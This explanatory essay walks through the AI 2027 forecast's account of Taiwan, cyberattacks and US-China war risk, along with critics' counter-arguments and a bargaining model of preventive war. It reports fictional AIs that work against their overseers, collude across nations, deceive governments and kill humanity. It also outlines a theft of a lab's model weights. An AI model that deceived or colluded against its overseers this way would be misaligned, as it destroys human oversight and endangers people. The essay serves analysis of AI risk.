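# Taiwan, cyberattacks and the risk of war in the AI 2027 scenario

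## What AI 2027 says about Taiwan, cyberattacks and war

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It follows an American AI company and a Chinese one, month by month, as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Both governments consider military action during the race. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. Neither government takes these steps. China steals one of the American company's models, and the two countries hack each other, move forces around Taiwan and build new weapons, but they never fight a war.

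Five people wrote AI 2027 and published it online on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student specializing in AI hardware. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a narrative. The team started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. The AI Futures Project also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The team offers the scenario as a prediction, not as advice, and thinks AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario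 depicts.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the decisive advances, but it was not their median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The authors' timelines then lengthened before shortening again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

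### The two companies and what they compete for

OpenBrain is the scenario's leading American AI company and DeepCent its leading Chinese one. Both are fictional, because the authors did not want to single out a real firm. OpenBrain builds a series of systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each to speed up the research that leads to the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help.

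A lead of this kind is easy to lose to theft, because a trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief still needs computing power ("compute") to run the model and train successors, and compute is much harder to steal. AI 2027 measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Taiwan matters to the supply of compute because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. American export controls keep the best of these chips out of China. In the story, China relies on smuggled chips, older chips it can still buy, and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier.

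### Mid-2026: a blockade, an invasion or a theft

By mid-2026 China has roughly 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, about 3 million H100-equivalents, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies and preferred physical manufacturing. But hawks in the Party warn that he can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it fully. He starts to nationalize Chinese AI research around DeepCent and creates a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, a guarded site with a giant data center and secure housing for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there.

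Taiwan first comes up here, when other Party members discuss "extreme measures to neutralize the West's chip advantage". AI 2027 names two such measures, both as questions: a blockade or a full invasion. A blockade stops an island's traffic by military force. AI 2027 does not mention a quarantine, a more limited control of shipping that the attacker presents as law enforcement. The discussion leads to no action.

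China's leadership does pursue espionage. Chinese intelligence believes that spies inside OpenBrain could help it steal the company's model weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders decide to wait for a better model rather than steal Agent-1 now, accepting the risk that OpenBrain's security will become too strong for them.

### February 2027: the theft and the American reply

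In February 2027, OpenBrain shows the National Security Council and the Department of Defense Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies in parallel, and the Department of Defense sees a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way, which a footnote suggests could be an arms buildup around Taiwan. The President decides against nationalizing OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defense contract.

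The requirements come too late. Chinese leaders order the theft, which the authors describe in some detail:

- An insider's administrator credentials, given willingly or not, let the attackers into servers that run copies of Agent-2.
- The attackers extract encryption keys from the servers' protected memory and wait for, or trigger, a routine update of the model.
- About 25 servers then leak about 4% of the file each, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic.

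The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic flags the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable.

The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. By this time the CDZ holds 40% of China's AI compute, about 2 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts of power. DeepCent has already cut the site's network off from all outside networks (an air gap) and sealed off parts of the project from one another. The cyberattacks fail to do "serious, immediate damage".

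Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to signal that they are serious. AI 2027 gives no numbers of ships or aircraft, and no clash follows. Meanwhile, DeepCent takes about a month to get the stolen model running efficiently. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and their first task is to prevent another theft.

### August 2027: two sets of contingency plans

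Over the next five months OpenBrain automates its coding with Agent-3 and then much of its research. In August the White House grasps what this means. Defense officials start to take seriously questions that had been hypothetical a year before, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead could make one side so good at cyberwarfare that the other ends up blind and defenseless. A lead large enough to let one state disarm or dominate another is a decisive lead, and both governments now plan around the possibility that the other might get one.

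At this point the United States is ahead on almost every measure. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China holds 10%. DeepCent is two months behind. Its AIs speed up its research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for the Americans, and AI 2027 attributes the gap mainly to China's shortage of compute. China's one advantage is centralization. DeepCent uses nearly all of the country's compute, and the CDZ has grown to 5 million H100-equivalents and 4 gigawatts. America's weak point is its dependence on Taiwan, an island within China's reach, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

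The US government starts with defensive measures. It tightens chip export restrictions, has OpenBrain further limit its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. It then prepares in case the US lead shrinks. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, it could take data centers from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

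The White House asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort, using physical force such as missiles, drones or bombs. The attacks would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to head off an imminent attack. The plan does not come up again in the story. Diplomats also sketch an arms control treaty for AI, but officials prefer to widen America's lead unilaterally.

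Beijing reaches many of the same conclusions but discusses its options with more urgency because it is falling behind. The doves want to try to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data center. The hawks urge action against Taiwan because of TSMC. Neither group gets its way. China also has an obvious interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

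### October 2027: the vote that splits the story

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned, meaning it has not adopted the goals and rules OpenBrain tried to train into it, and the company's safety researchers find signs that it is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo about this to the *New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

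The participants in this debate again consider force, as a way to slow down without losing the American lead. DeepCent is still only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up that lead unless the government could either sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes, or get a treaty at the last minute. The participants consider both options "extreme and unlikely". The committee then votes 6–4, and AI 2027 includes an ending for each outcome.

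### The race ending: concessions refused

The AI Futures Project wrote this branch first, based on what seemed most plausible to the team. The committee votes to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests rather than OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 appears to offer, among other things, untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race.

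DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that the AIs themselves are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. China does not respond to the refusal by attacking Taiwan or anything else.

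An arms buildup follows in 2028. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to develop terrifying weapons, including an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises weapons that could withstand them. The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 lists possible weapons, including undersea drones that find and follow an enemy's nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once, and small explosive drones that spies could smuggle into a country and launch at data centers and military bases from a few kilometers away.

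By 2029 both countries have these arsenals, but neither has used them. After long debate, in which AIs assist both sides, the governments agree to end the buildup. The central term, proposed by the AIs, is that each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that supposedly wants both nations to flourish. The agreement is a sham, because Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, had already agreed in 2028 to support each other against the humans, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. It keeps the peace between the two states until mid-2030, when it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

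### The slowdown ending: threats, then a treaty

The AI Futures Project wrote the other branch by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. In this branch, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain gathers enough evidence against Agent-4 to shut it down and replaces it with Safer-1, a more transparent model with a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so in November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, as the August plan had foreseen, and the company's share of world compute rises to 50%.

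China comes closest to war in December. The two companies' systems are about equally capable, and both projects are so well defended that cyberwarfare has reached a deadlock, although American attacks and the precautions against them still slow DeepCent by about a quarter. But OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, and AIs now do all the research on both sides, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up the difference. China increasingly fears that America will build a lead China can never close. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. AI 2027 adds a single line on Taiwan: "They were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway…"

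A footnote at this point cites a report on how far the logic of nuclear deterrence applies to advanced AI. Under the report's theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), great powers deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

Diplomats discuss five options: do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two programs into one international project, or set up an international regulator. The engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government wants to look like it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks would guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing. The United States tightens export controls again and requires location tracking on all chips.

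By February 2028 the extra compute has put OpenBrain slightly ahead, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. It also has hundreds of thousands of AI agents planning ways to disrupt the CDZ through its chip deliveries, its power supply and its few human staff. The President asks OpenBrain's latest model, Safer-3, for strategic advice and gets three options:

- America could hold its AIs back, and China would overtake it.
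- America could race hard until it is able to crush China militarily or bring it down from within. China might see this coming and go to war first, possibly with nuclear weapons, and is already making vague threats to that effect.
- The two countries could make a deal that gives each most of what it wants.

The President chooses to race, reasoning that China may not go to war and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. Leaders in Beijing get similar arguments from DeepCent's model. Both countries build up a robot economy, and by May many of the new robots are drones and missiles.

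A bargain between the American and Chinese AIs ends the confrontation. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4, the American superintelligence, that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, with most going to the American side, and draft a second treaty as a decoy for the public. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 gives Beijing only the decoy. Both governments sign and begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. They replace them at the same rate so that neither can gain by backing out halfway.

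Tensions ease in August, and AI 2027 says the treaty has averted war "for now, and perhaps forever". Around 2030, the Chinese government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup aided by drones overthrows it. The superintelligences on both sides had been planning this for years.

### The options in date order

| When | Side | Option | What the side does |
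|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China | Blockade or invade Taiwan | Party members discuss it; no action |
| Mid-2026 to February 2027 | China | Steal OpenBrain's weights | Waits for Agent-2, then steals it |
| February 2027 | United States | Sabotage DeepCent by cyberattack | Attacks, without serious immediate damage |
| February 2027 | Both | Show force around Taiwan | Both reposition forces; no clash |
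| August 2027 | United States | Kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers | Asks the Pentagon for a plan; never attacks |
| August 2027 | China | Steal weights again, perhaps by infiltrating a data center | Doves propose it; no second theft |
| August 2027 | China | Act against Taiwan and TSMC | Hawks urge it; no action |
| August 2027 | China | Arms control treaty | Approaches American diplomats, without result |
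| October 2027 | United States | Sabotage the Chinese project, probably by kinetic strikes, to make a slowdown affordable | Sets it aside as extreme and unlikely |
| November 2027, race ending | China | Pause treaty | Offers unprecedented concessions; the President refuses |
| 2028, race ending | Both | Arms buildup | Both build new weapons and do not use them |
| 2029, race ending | Both | End the buildup and share one AI | Both agree, to terms that serve the AIs |
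| December 2027, slowdown ending | China | War, if it cannot get a mutual slowdown | Considers it; does not attack |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Both | Pause, joint project or international regulator | Neither commits to any of them |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | China | Threaten war | Makes vague threats; does not act on them |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | United States | Race to win, or make a deal | Races |
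| July 2028, slowdown ending | Both | Treaty that the AIs negotiate | Both sign and start replacing their chips |

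## The case that China would move against Taiwan earlier

In AI 2027, Chinese officials consider acting against Taiwan three times and hold back each time. Soon after the scenario appeared, one reader commented that an invasion seemed extremely likely, especially if Chinese leaders feared that America would reach superintelligence first. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, turns 100 in 2027, and many people had already named that year as a likely time for a conflict. The reader also thought that China would probably know about Agent-3, the system that automates OpenBrain's coding, and could prepare an attack for the spring.

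In AI 2027, Beijing would have months of warning about Agent-3. Chinese spies inside OpenBrain already know Agent-2's full capabilities in January 2027. OpenBrain starts developing Agent-3 in March, and the last spy stays in place until the wiretaps in August.

Later events strengthen the objection. In February China steals Agent-2, a less risky way to catch up than war. By the end of the year it has lost its spies, its diplomacy has failed and its position is getting worse every month, while most of America's AI chips still come from Taiwan. AI 2027 barely explains why the General Secretary waits.

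Another reader thought a blockade would be enough. This reader wrote that if China's leaders believed AI 2027, they should probably blockade Taiwan at once, because nothing else would equalize access to chips within a few years. They would have to weigh the risks against the chance that China's own chip industry catches up in time. The reader doubted that China could keep a blockade from escalating.

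Critics who expect an earlier move often merge three claims that need different evidence: that China would attack because of AI, that it would attack anyway, and that a forecast should include the chance of either. The first depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, and the second on military and political facts that have little to do with AI. The third is right if the chance of war is large enough to matter, even if no war comes.

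### An attack because of AI

The boldest version comes from a pseudonymous forum writer, mp, in *mp's Shortform*, who thought it made sense for China to invade "as soon as this summer", meaning the summer of 2026. mp assumed that leaders act rationally and with full information, and gave five reasons:

- China loses if it waits for its own chip industry to mature, because by then the United States will have a robot army that can cheaply defend the Taiwan Strait.
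- American AI depends on Taiwan for much more than TSMC, including chip designers and the manufacturer Foxconn.
- AI may start to improve itself, and each year of delay gives American labs another $500 billion of equipment.
- The Communist Party can't be sure of keeping power in a world with very strong AI.
- A later American president may be more willing than Donald Trump to fight for Taiwan.

One respondent pointed out that the United States had just started selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and that an invasion would probably destroy TSMC, China's main source of compute. The respondent thought that if China really believed in self-improving AI, it would use diplomacy to get more chips and invest in its AI industry. mp replied that China has little reason to care about factories whose output it mostly can't buy.

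The disagreement is partly about what China would want from an attack. The likely destruction of TSMC's factories is a strong reason not to invade if China wants to use them, but destroying them would be enough if it only wants to deny them to America. Losing the factories would still hurt China somewhat in AI 2027, where it relies partly on smuggled Taiwanese chips.

Another reply to mp questioned whether Beijing thinks about AI this way. On this view, Chinese leaders regard the huge American spending on frontier models as mostly a waste, and are content to replicate the results six months to a year later. Leaders who believed this would not start a war over chips. AI 2027 assumes otherwise, since its General Secretary commits fully to AI in mid-2026. This makes mp's argument that China would move earlier stronger as an objection to the scenario, where Chinese leaders fear losing the race,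 than as a prediction about the real China.

AI 2027 also acknowledges that China has a motive to move against Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese hawks urge action because of TSMC, and in December 2027 China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The critics dispute that leaders with this motive would keep deciding not to act.

### A story with an invasion in late 2026

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* shows what might follow if they decided the other way. It takes most of AI 2027's technical assumptions as given and changes the politics. Its author did not think it the most likely future, and meant "optimistic" partly as a joke: the story contains a depression and a war, and the good news is that superhuman AI does not arrive this decade. It goes like this:

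1. In 2025 a trade war turns into what people call a "Second Great Depression". Most AI companies fail or come close to it, and OpenBrain only quadruples its compute.
2. By early 2026 America has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain scavenges existing chips instead of ordering new ones. China, with mostly old or smuggled chips, can't keep up even with OpenBrain's slow growth.
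3. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than it had planned. America stays out, partly because it now imports so little from Taiwan that many politicians don't much care.
4. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands.
5. America and China each start building a giant chip factory, which will take more than four years. Until then neither can add much compute. The American president also caps the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.
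6. In early 2027 DeepCent, which has no such cap, has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. But the model's copies think too much alike to do the work of thousands of people, and they only triple the speed of research.
7. By late 2027 progress has slowed to a crawl, and the world is heading for an "AI winter", a long slump in the field.

In this story, China had always planned to take Taiwan, and its shortage of compute only moves the date forward. This claim is more modest than mp's and easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that AI would cause a war Beijing would otherwise have avoided.

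The long delay to AI depends not only on the war but also on the depression, which has already cut investment and chip supplies before Chinese troops land. The weakness of DeepCent's copies is a technical assumption, although the author describes the changes as primarily political. One commenter called this assumption very questionable. No such depression has happened, and China had not invaded by early December 2026.

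America's decision to stay out is easier to believe. *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes the confusion after Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. The first American account of the meeting did not acknowledge that the two had discussed Taiwan. On the flight home, Trump said that they had discussed it at length, including American arms sales, and that he had listened to Xi's concerns but "didn't make a comment on it". Though this doesn't amount to a promise, a Chinese leader could read it as a sign that America might stand aside. mp's point about future presidents would then be a reason to hurry.

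The AI 2027 team, which had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, considered *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* the best entry so far but thought it ended too soon. The team agreed that a delay caused by the destruction of Taiwan's chip production was "indeed a plausible outcome", but wanted to know when human-level AI would finally arrive, what would happen in 2028 and 2029, and how things would end for humanity.

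This is a fair criticism. A war that delays AI for several years may only postpone the dangerous part of the race, and could make it worse. Another commenter suggested that by about 2030 the two sides might have similarly powerful and similarly misaligned systems, with neither able to slow down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain can give up its lead because America has spare compute to give it. A war over Taiwan might use up that spare compute years before anyone discovers that an AI is misaligned.

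### An attack for other reasons

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and much of the evidence that it might attack has nothing to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* collects some of this evidence. China is building invasion barges that resemble the artificial harbors used in the Normandy landings, and practicing landings with civilian vehicle ferries. Its exercises around Taiwan have become so frequent that it could quickly turn one into a full blockade. Its leaders may see the next few years as their best chance, before slower growth and a demographic crisis weaken China relative to America. Xi, then 72, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

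Xi wants the PLA to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, its centenary, but that is not a plan to start one. The goal is therefore decent evidence of China's future capability but weak evidence that it will decide to attack. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) reported during large Chinese live-fire exercises in late December 2025 that the US military had spent five years assuming that China was preparing to take Taiwan by force as soon as 2027. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led the US Pacific Command, dismissed 2027 as "just one date", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He expected American and Taiwanese forces to be stronger relative to China's by then.

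A crisis could also start with a much smaller action than an invasion. OODA Loop's *A Taiwan Crisis Is Coming — and Xi May Not Wait* describes how the Chinese Coast Guard contacted three ships in international waters near eastern Taiwan and demanded to know where they had come from and where they were going. It let them pass, but it was claiming a right to police the traffic, as China would in a quarantine. The brief suggests that the critical moment may be January 2028, when Taiwan holds its next presidential election. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, that falls between China's first talk of war and its vague threats in February.

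Limited pressure on Taiwan might help China in the AI race even if China did not intend it to. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, China could impose a blockade or seize some outlying islands and then bargain. An American government that did not take advanced AI seriously might loosen its chip export controls as part of a settlement, and might even see this as opening a market for American companies. The post also says that a war that began over sovereignty could turn into a war over AI if leaders recognized the importance of advanced AI during the fighting. Attacks on chip factories and data centers would then become likely, and cooperation on safety would become very hard.

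*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a much larger conflict, in which a war over Taiwan joins the wars over Ukraine and Iran. According to the post, Russia and China coordinate against the United States, whose commitments in Europe and the Middle East keep it from concentrating on Asia. The United States has even moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf because of the war with Iran. If that war drags on, China's opportunity would come at about the time its army is due to be ready. According to the post, however, the war could also have the opposite effect, because an American victory would probably give the United States more control over Middle Eastern oil and so more leverage over China's supplies. A formal declaration of independence by Taiwan would lead to war whatever happened elsewhere.

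The post then describes what might follow if Russia, China and Iran won and Taiwan came firmly under Chinese control. Economic warfare might burst America's AI bubble, and China's AI industry might become the world's best by 2030 or earlier. The post presents this as one possible future and gives no probability. Readers disagreed about whether China would gain. One expected the collapse of trade to set back AI in both countries. Another wanted Kokotajlo's team to revise AI 2027's compute forecast to allow for China roughly matching America's compute by cutting off its supply from Taiwan.

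On this claim too, AI 2027 concedes more than its critics notice. A footnote in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that China considers a blockade or invasion in AI 2027 only in response to America's compute advantage. But the slowdown ending describes China as "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway", so the scenario accepts that China has other reasons to attack and is already getting ready. However, it mentions these preparations only when the AI race has brought China close to war, and they never start a war by themselves.

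### Whether the forecast should have included a war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mainly makes an argument about forecasting, and says it does not aim to show that war is likely. At the time, Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and around 37% before 2030. The author believed that these figures excluded blockades and other limited actions, and that markets on limited conflict gave higher probabilities. The author, who disclaimed any expertise on China, thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

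The chance that China invades Taiwan before superintelligence arrives depends on how fast AI progresses. It is 22% if superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and 37% if it arrives two years later. If China has not invaded by the end of 2027, there is still a 19% chance that it does so in the next two years (the 15-point difference divided by the remaining 78).

The post accepts that forecasters who expected AI to take off in about 2027 could reasonably treat an unrelated war as unlikely. That is generous, since 22% is already a substantial risk. The post argues that this stopped being reasonable once some of them expected superintelligence in the 2030s. A model of AI progress can leave out such shocks, but its makers should say so clearly and, if the chance of one is significant, estimate it. According to the post, the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention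 the possibility of conflict. A later scenario did include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, but only in 2034 and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the post was misleading about the team's timelines. The author had relied on a version of the team's model with Lifland's median settings, which put automated coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. After the exchange, the author changed the text to say that only "some of the forecasters" had medians in the 2030s.

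The team's timelines have shortened since then, which leaves less time for an unrelated war to come first. The 22% figure is also out of date, because part of the period it covered has passed without an invasion. The request for a number still seems reasonable, since AI 2027 doesn't estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan. Its introduction compares predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting a third world war in that year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues warn repeatedly that they are uncertain. But they don't say how much of the uncertainty comes from Taiwan, so AI 2027 concedes less on this claim than on the other two.

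Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, raised a similar problem in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published six days after the scenario. He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compared the team's step-by-step method to planning a construction project on the assumption that nothing goes wrong. Harms listed tariffs, terrorist attacks, scandals and new regulations as things that do go wrong, and added that a superpower may start a war with its neighbor, hinting that he meant Taiwan. Such surprises can slow AI down by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. He said this is why the single most likely story has humans losing control at the end of 2027, while the median is probably around 2030 or 2031. Harms's own most likely date was slightly later, in 2028.

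Harms partly excused the team, because he saw no good way around the problem. Adding a few strange events would make the story more realistic, but also less likely, because any particular strange event is improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that ten different shocks, including a war over Taiwan, each have an independent 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The chance that none of them happens is about 35%, so a story without shocks will probably turn out to be wrong. But the chance that a war over Taiwan is the only shock is about 4%, so a forecaster who has to choose a single story should choose the one without shocks.

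This excuse works only for shocks that are individually unlikely, and Harms's own expectations suggest that a blockade of Taiwan may not be one. In the month-by-month part of his MIRI essay, he thinks it "decently likely" that Taiwan is at least under blockade by August 2027, with an invasion perhaps looming in October. He expects Trump to have backed off, though he also imagines a war between great powers that turns nuclear. He expects supply disruption around Taiwan to have helped slow AI progress by September, when he thinks it is too early for Agent-4. If a blockade is about as likely as not, a method of picking the most plausible next step should at least have come close to including one.

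Harms's case for a blockade also doesn't depend on China losing the AI race. He was not convinced that Chinese leaders feel they are falling behind, and he would not have been surprised if China were level with America or even ahead by August 2027 because better algorithms had made up for its shortage of hardware. He still expected an early move on Taiwan, so evidence that Chinese leaders don't fear losing the race would not be enough to refute him.

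## The case that the losing side would sabotage or strike AI projects

An attack on Taiwan would cut off America's supply of new chips, but OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. A Chinese leader who expected to lose the race within months might prefer to attack OpenBrain's project directly. Scott Alexander raises this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense as nuclear weapons. The country that gets it first would have good reason to use it at once, perhaps to bring about a bloodless regime change. The country on track to get it second would therefore have "a strong incentive to flip the gameboard". If everyone can see that America is three months ahead, he writes, China may have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, such as physical strikes on American data centers. He adds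 that the danger would, at best, create an opening for a deal.

In the scenario's race ending, China is also three months behind in November 2027, when the President refuses a treaty and China does not attack. So one of the scenario's authors sees a strong incentive for a move that the scenario leaves out. The theory behind his argument comes mostly from general works on war and AI, not from responses to AI 2027, so applying it to OpenBrain and DeepCent takes some interpretation.

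### Why promises of restraint fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. But nobody can enforce the settlement later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept the guarantee. But both know that it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can. In AI 2027, the President could sincerely promise never to use Agent-5 against the Chinese government, but the General Secretary would have no way to hold him or his successors to it.

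Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for this kind of failure. Two states divide a stream of benefits worth one unit in each period. State 1 is getting stronger and state 2 weaker. Either can fight, which destroys some of the benefits but settles who gets the rest. State 2 attacks in period t if:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can expect to secure by fighting in period t, counting all later periods too. M₁(t+1) is what state 1 could secure by fighting one period later.
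- B is the total value of the benefits, present and future, if nobody fights.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period. It follows that B = 1/(1 − δ).

The left side is how much state 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the two states save by not fighting. If power shifts by more than the surplus, no credible offer can prevent the war.

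Powell's condition follows from the best offer state 1 can credibly make. State 1 can give up all of this period's benefits, worth 1. From the next period on, it can promise only what it couldn't take back by force, which is B − M₁(t+1). The whole offer is worth 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)] to state 2 today, and state 2 attacks if it can get more than that by fighting. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

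For an illustration with invented numbers, let America be state 1, China state 2 and each period a month, with δ = 0.99, so that B = 100. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the benefits and give the rest to the winner, and that America would have a 60% chance of winning today. By fighting now, America could expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 and China 0.4 × 80 = 32. Together that makes 80, so the surplus from peace is 20. What happens depends on how much America's chance of winning rises by next month:

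| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| America's chance of winning next month | 65% | 95% |
| What America could secure by fighting next month | 52 | 76 |
| Growth in America's power, δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) | 3.5 | 27.2 |
| Surplus from peace | 20 | 20 |
| America's best credible offer to China | 48.5 | 24.8 |
| What China can secure by fighting now | 32 | 32 |
| Result | A bargain is possible | China attacks |

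The speed of the shift matters more than its final size. If America's chance of winning rose from 60% to 95% at five points a month, China would end up just as weak, but the condition would never hold, because China would never lose more by waiting another month than by fighting.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. But better algorithms don't immediately become military power. In the race ending, the US and China spend 2028 building the new weapons, which suggests that military power would shift more slowly. The exception would be if defense officials are right to fear that a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could be enough by itself.

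With the numbers above, a war that destroyed more than about 28% of the benefits would not be worth starting even if America were certain to win next month. If war destroyed half or more, no shift in power could satisfy Powell's condition, whatever the starting odds. The condition therefore gives little reason to expect a deliberate nuclear war over AI. A limited attack could more easily meet it, because it would destroy much less.

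But a limited attack may also achieve less. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that this theory of war does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems especially strong for attacks on data centers. If China destroyed some of OpenBrain's data centers and America rebuilt them, China would face the same choice again, against a more hostile America.

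In Powell's model, war can break out even when both states know everything relevant about each other and neither makes a mistake. He points to 1939, when Britain became increasingly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. In AI 2027, China learns about Agent-3's capabilities and design, and about the plans for Agent-4, before it loses its last spy. If Powell is right, such good intelligence could make an attack more likely.

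Powell's condition also covers surprise attacks, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. If war destroys 20% of the benefits and both states are patient, bargaining fails once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. This could matter in February 2028 of the slowdown ending, when OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI agents planning ways to disrupt the CDZ and China would have reason to worry about waiting.

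Concessions can also shift power. States sometimes bargain over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, and giving one up can invite further demands. Chips are an obvious concession for America to offer China in exchange for peace, but they would help DeepCent catch up, so America would have to worry about how China might use them.

Powell describes a quite different path to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would cost more than fighting once. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he worried about the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely. The 2028 arms buildup in AI 2027 could create similar pressure, but the economies paying for it are growing extraordinarily fast, which makes the cost easier to bear.

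### Deterrence by sabotage

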